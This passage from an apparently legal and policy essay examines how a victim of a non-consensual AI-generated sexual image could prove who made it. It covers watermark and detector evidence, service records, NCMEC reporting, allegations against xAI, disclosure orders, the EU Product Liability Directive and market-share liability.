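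Specialisation is stronger evidence of intent for some models than for others. If an adapter has clearly learned to make CSAM, it is hard to imagine a lawful reason for it. An actor might have made an adapter that combines his own face with nudity, so for adapters of adults like this the court would also need to know whether the person shown consented. An ordinary portrait adapter shows almost nothing about intent, so the prosecutor would need evidence from outside the file.

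The tests may be least useful against operators of nudify services, whose purpose is the most obvious. An operator can put a simple interface on a general image editor without modifying the model, so the tests would find no specialisation. His advertisements would then be better evidence of his purpose than the model. Mai and colleagues note that the editing operations involved are individually harmless and common in legitimate software.

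If courts start to rely on these tests, they will face a conflict over secrecy. Publishing a detector helps abusers learn how to evade it. Mai and colleagues leave open whether researchers should release detectors publicly or only to vetted people. But a defendant's expert cannot properly challenge a result without knowing how the detector works and how often it fails.

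## Can a victim prove who did it?

Even a flawless laboratory test would only identify the model that made the picture, but Helen has to sue a person or a company. She may not need a test to find the man from the climbing gym. Her friend can tell her which account posted the picture in the group chat, and other members will have the same message on their phones. That may be enough to prove that he shared it, but not that he made it, because he could say a stranger sent it to him. The message also doesn't show which app, adapter or base model was used.

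The Tennessee teenagers' case started similarly. According to the original *Class Action Complaint*, an anonymous Instagram user told one of them in December 2025 that someone she knew had made sexual images of her. Police arrested the man later that month and searched his phone.

### What records each route leaves

How much further Helen can get depends on how he made the picture.

| How he made it | Records that may exist | Main gap |
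|---|---|---|
| Closed service, such as Grok | Account, IP address, requests and pictures | The account may be in a false name |
| Nudify app | Uploaded photograph, payment, app-store purchase, the operator's hosting account | The operator may be abroad or delete its records |
| Adapter downloaded from a host | Uploader's account, listing, possibly a log of downloads | Nothing about what people did with the file |
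| Model on his own computer | Files and software on the computer | Nobody else has a copy |

A closed service can hold the most information about who made an image. In a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, said that when the company suspects a user of exploiting children, it now reports the user's name, email address and phone number where it has them, plus IP addresses and data about each session. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and the internet provider's records usually show who pays for it. That may be a household or a café, so police still have to establish who was using the connection. Phone companies often give many customers the same IP address at once, in which case investigators also need a port number to tell them apart.

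The name on an account may not identify the person who used it. In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what* reports that xAI alleges he opened several accounts "using false identities". An IP address or payment record may still lead to the person behind such an account, if the company kept it.

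Not every company keeps records that could identify a user, or passes them on. Invoke AI, whose software lets people make pictures with image models, sent NCMEC 2,838 reports of suspected child exploitation in 2025. None contained usable location data, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

The operator of a nudify app receives the photograph of Helen and the customer's money, but she may spend months trying to deliver court papers to the operator, as the girl suing ClothOff did. Companies that do business with the operator may be easier to reach. A card company's records could show that the man from the climbing gym paid the app on the evening before the picture appeared, but not what he made with it.

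A model host can identify the account that uploaded the adapter, and it may have logged the IP addresses that downloaded it. Few people have an innocent reason to download an adapter made to depict one amateur climber, so a record of that download is useful evidence, unlike a record of someone downloading a popular art style.

### What a seized device adds

If he ran the model at home, the evidence is on his computer, which the police can search and Helen can't. Mai and colleagues point out that a watermarked image on a seized device can help distinguish making an image from only possessing it. In England this can decide the case, because possessing an intimate image of an adult is not a crime.

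Suppose the police find the picture of Helen and an image model on his computer, and he says that a stranger sent him the picture. At first they consider the two explanations equally likely. Then a detector finds the watermark of the model on his computer. If he made the picture there, it should carry that mark. If a stranger made it, it carries the mark only if the stranger happened to use the same model. If 20% of such pictures come from that model, the chance that he made this one rises from 50% to

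1 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 83%

The detector's rate of missed marks cancels out because it affects both explanations equally. The calculation ignores false matches, which an earlier section discussed. If 60% of such pictures came from the model, the chance would be only about 63%, so a match with a very popular model is weak evidence of who used it.

Neither figure alone would justify a criminal conviction. The police would also look for Helen's climbing photographs, an adapter trained on her face, a saved request, or a file dated before the group chat post. If the mark belongs to a closed service, they can ask the company whether he had an account and what he requested. If he never used the service, the mark supports his story.

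### One report about 7,000 images

US law requires American companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC but does not specify what a report must contain (The Washington Times, 2026). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 10% of the industry's reports that year had too little information to show where the offence happened. NCMEC makes these reports available to federal police but cannot send them to the police force for the area.

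The Wyoming woman alleges that xAI sent only one report about her, in February 2026, after her stepfather asked Grok for a scene of violent abuse. He is said to have made some 7,000 images. Lieff Cabraser says that the report included only the original, innocent family photograph, and that xAI's silence about the missing IP address held up the investigation for weeks. One complete report might have been enough to find the stepfather. xAI did not respond to requests for comment from Michigan Public and CyberScoop, and no court has ruled on these allegations.

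The plaintiffs also allege that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because the company declined to include information about its users. NCMEC's figures support that percentage for 2025, but it describes the reports as xAI first sent them. The law firm's summary leaves out that xAI resubmitted its past reports with more information after NCMEC took the problem to X Corp., the company behind the social network X. Fernández wrote that xAI had done this for 28,255 users by 10 January 2026. Resubmitting the reports helped, but an internet provider may have deleted its own records by the time a corrected report arrives.

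His letter is harder to reconcile with the alleged February report. He wrote that every report xAI submitted in 2026 contained the fuller data, meaning names, email addresses and phone numbers where available. He added that the company had also begun to include IP addresses, but didn't say when. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) reports that NCMEC told the committee in August that xAI's reports now included users' IP addresses and image requests and, in most cases, a location. So a February report could have lacked an IP address even if the letter is accurate. The allegation that xAI ignored investigators is more serious, because a company can answer a direct question about one man whatever its routine reports include. xAI might reply that the investigators had not used the proper legal process, which the letter mentions.

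Reports also often fail to show what part AI played. Stanford CIS explains that NCMEC's form had a single checkbox for AI, which a company might tick for old abuse images in its training data or for a new picture a user had made. Amazon later reviewed its 1.1 million reports and found that 99.6% were false alarms. This probably explains why NCMEC now counts just over 400,000 AI-related reports for 2025 instead of 1.5 million. In more than 200,000 of those, the reporting company gave too little detail to show how AI was used.

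None of this reporting would help Helen, because the duty covers only the exploitation of children. A company that notices someone making sexual pictures of an adult has no federal duty to tell anyone.

### Which model was behind the Tennessee app?

Although the police in Tennessee had the man, his phone and the pictures, the plaintiffs named a different company in July from the one they had sued in March. In the original complaint, they alleged that police had told one girl's mother he used xAI's technology through a phone app. Their lawyers alleged the rest "on information and belief", which American lawyers say when they think a claim is true but cannot yet prove it. They reasoned that xAI had not released Grok for download, so an app could use it only by sending each request to xAI's servers.

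The amended complaint alleges that the app relied on Stability AI's image tools. Both versions could be partly right, because an app can use several models or change suppliers without its customers noticing. But they lead to different cases, one about how xAI ran a service and the other about how Stability trained and released a model.

An early assumption about which model made an image can also distort other evidence. The original complaint dated the production of one girl's images to between 28 July and 6 December 2025. She saw them on 6 December, but 28 July is the day xAI released Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, so it is the right starting point only if Grok made the images. One of the files used a photograph from August 2024, which another model could have altered nearly a year before Grok Imagine existed.

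The app's operator could settle the question with records of which model handled each request. Even if the operator refuses, xAI could help by searching its logs for the app's account at the times the man used it. Finding nothing would help to clear xAI. Stability has no such logs, so it would have to rely on the pictures, which the police have. The methods described earlier can sometimes trace a set of pictures to a family of models, though they often fail if somebody has heavily retrained the model.

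### Orders to disclose

Courts can make companies hand over some of this evidence. In England, Helen could ask for a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1973 case in which a drug company made customs officials reveal who had imported a product that infringed its patent. The order can bind someone innocently involved in another person's wrongdoing, so a payment company or model host might have to name its customer. Helen would normally have to pay that company's costs. In the United States, she could sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from companies that might identify him. Many American courts first require evidence that the claim has substance, to protect anonymous speech, but a sexual picture of a woman who never agreed to it should meet that test.

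Each court order may reveal only the next name to pursue. An app store might identify a shell company, whose bank might identify an agent in another country. A court order also can't produce records that nobody kept.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further by letting a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. According to the preamble, a company may have to compile new documents from its existing evidence, so an image service might have to search its logs for Helen's photograph.

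The directive also makes the defect itself easier to prove, because the court presumes one in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the victim proves a defect and her damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

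These rules help most against an operator who has records and refuses to produce them. They help much less when Helen doesn't know whose model made the picture, because they concern whether a known product was defective and caused the harm. An open-weight developer may never have had request logs to produce. Helen might argue that the last presumption also covers which model was involved, but she would need evidence that it was probably the defendant's model, such as a watermark match. The directive doesn't apply to a claim against the man from the climbing gym, because he supplied no product. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault-based AI claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

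### When the evidence points to several companies

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could show that he had not caused the injury, a rule called alternative liability.

Suppose a man made a sexual picture of Helen, had accounts with two nudify apps and threw away his phone, so she can't prove which app he used. The rule in *Summers v. Tice* could help her. In that case two hunters carelessly fired towards the plaintiff, and each had to prove that his shot hadn't caused the injury. Both app operators acted wrongly towards Helen, and either may have records that would clear it. The rule fits less well if the man also had an image model at home, because the source might then be a company she hasn't sued. It also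 doesn't apply to a developer that took reasonable care, because both hunters had been careless.

The same court faced a much larger group of possible defendants in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). About 200 companies had made DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later, a daughter usually could not discover whose pills her mother had taken. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each was liable for damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

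Suppose a court applied this rule to image models. Helen sues three careless developers whose models account for 50%, 30% and 10% of pictures like hers, and the court sets her damages at $1,000,000. The developers pay $500,000, $300,000 and $100,000, so she receives $900,000. The first developer probably pays many women whom its model never harmed. But if 1,000 women win the same award, it pays $500 million in total, the same as if it had fully compensated the 500 women whose pictures its model made. If the shares are right, the rule is therefore fair on average, even though the amounts are inaccurate in each case.

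For image models, the market shares would probably be wrong. Download counts are public, but one download may lead to a single picture or a million, and much of the other information about open models is easy to falsify. The shares also depend on which market is chosen. In the Reddit searches described earlier, Alibaba's video model Wan had a 40% share in the sexual forums but only 16% in the general ones. On a $1,000,000 award, that is the difference between $400,000 and $160,000, and neither search counted the abusive videos people made with the model.

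As explained earlier, a watermark too unreliable to link one picture to a model could still help to estimate the model's share of a large collection. But this works only for models whose pictures are marked, so plaintiffs could have a good estimate of one developer's share and none for competitors that didn't use a watermark.

Market-share liability is also harder to apply to image models because they are less alike than DES pills were. The pills were almost identical, so each company's share of sales was a reasonable measure of the risk it created, whereas a filtered image model may have a large share of ordinary use and a small share of abuse. In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, New York's highest court denied a duty of care and also refused to apply market-share liability to handguns, partly because guns are not interchangeable and police can often identify the weapon. Wisconsin's Supreme Court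 was more flexible in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), when it let a boy poisoned by lead paint sue several makers of lead pigment even though their formulas differed.

Helen's case also differs from the DES cases, where the evidence had vanished over decades. The man from the climbing gym knows which model made her picture and may still have the app on his phone. A court will probably expect her to question him and examine his device before it makes companies pay on the basis of statistics. Her argument is much better if she has done that and he has destroyed the evidence. Even then, she has to persuade the court that the developers were careless, because market-share liability replaces only the proof of whose product it was.

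### What better records would cost

Many of these problems would be smaller if every service had to check its customers' identities and keep their requests and pictures. Amazon's representative told NCMEC that its AI systems "were intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. A government could forbid that design. Supporters of such a rule can point to xAI, whose reports became more useful once it included more about its users.

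But a log that could prove Helen's case would also contain the sexual picture of her, and a careless company might leak it. In 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found that a South Korean image-generation company had left a database of over 90,000 files open to anyone online, including explicit images, some of which appeared to show children. When a company keeps logs to protect victims, other people can also seek them for other purposes. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence.

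Most people whose requests a service logged would have done nothing wrong. A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality, or an abuse survivor who uses pictures to describe what happened to her, would have legitimate reasons for wanting privacy. If the service also reported requests automatically, a scanner with an error rate similar to Amazon's would send police the names of many innocent people. Amazon's false alarms came from scans of training data and named no users.

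Courts may not allow a rule that requires logging everyone's requests. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. In 2024 it accepted that governments may require the retention of IP addresses under strict conditions, so a rule limited to IP addresses would be easier to defend. American law protects anonymous speech, although in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages.

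Identity checks would also push some abusers towards models they can run at home, where nobody keeps a log. Checks before a download would not prevent this, because people can give false details or get a copy elsewhere. Strict checks would burden honest researchers more than they would burden anyone willing to evade them.

A narrower rule could require only services that edit photographs of real people to keep records. For a year, they would keep the account, IP address and time of each edit, along with a perceptual hash of the result, a short code that stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Helen could then ask a court to have her picture's code compared with the log, without the service having to store the picture. The police would learn which account made it, though the name on the account might be false. The rule would do little against an operator abroad who ignores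 it, and nothing about a model on a home computer. It would work best at large companies with lawful customers, such as xAI, where the woman in Wyoming alleges that the records existed and investigators could not get them.
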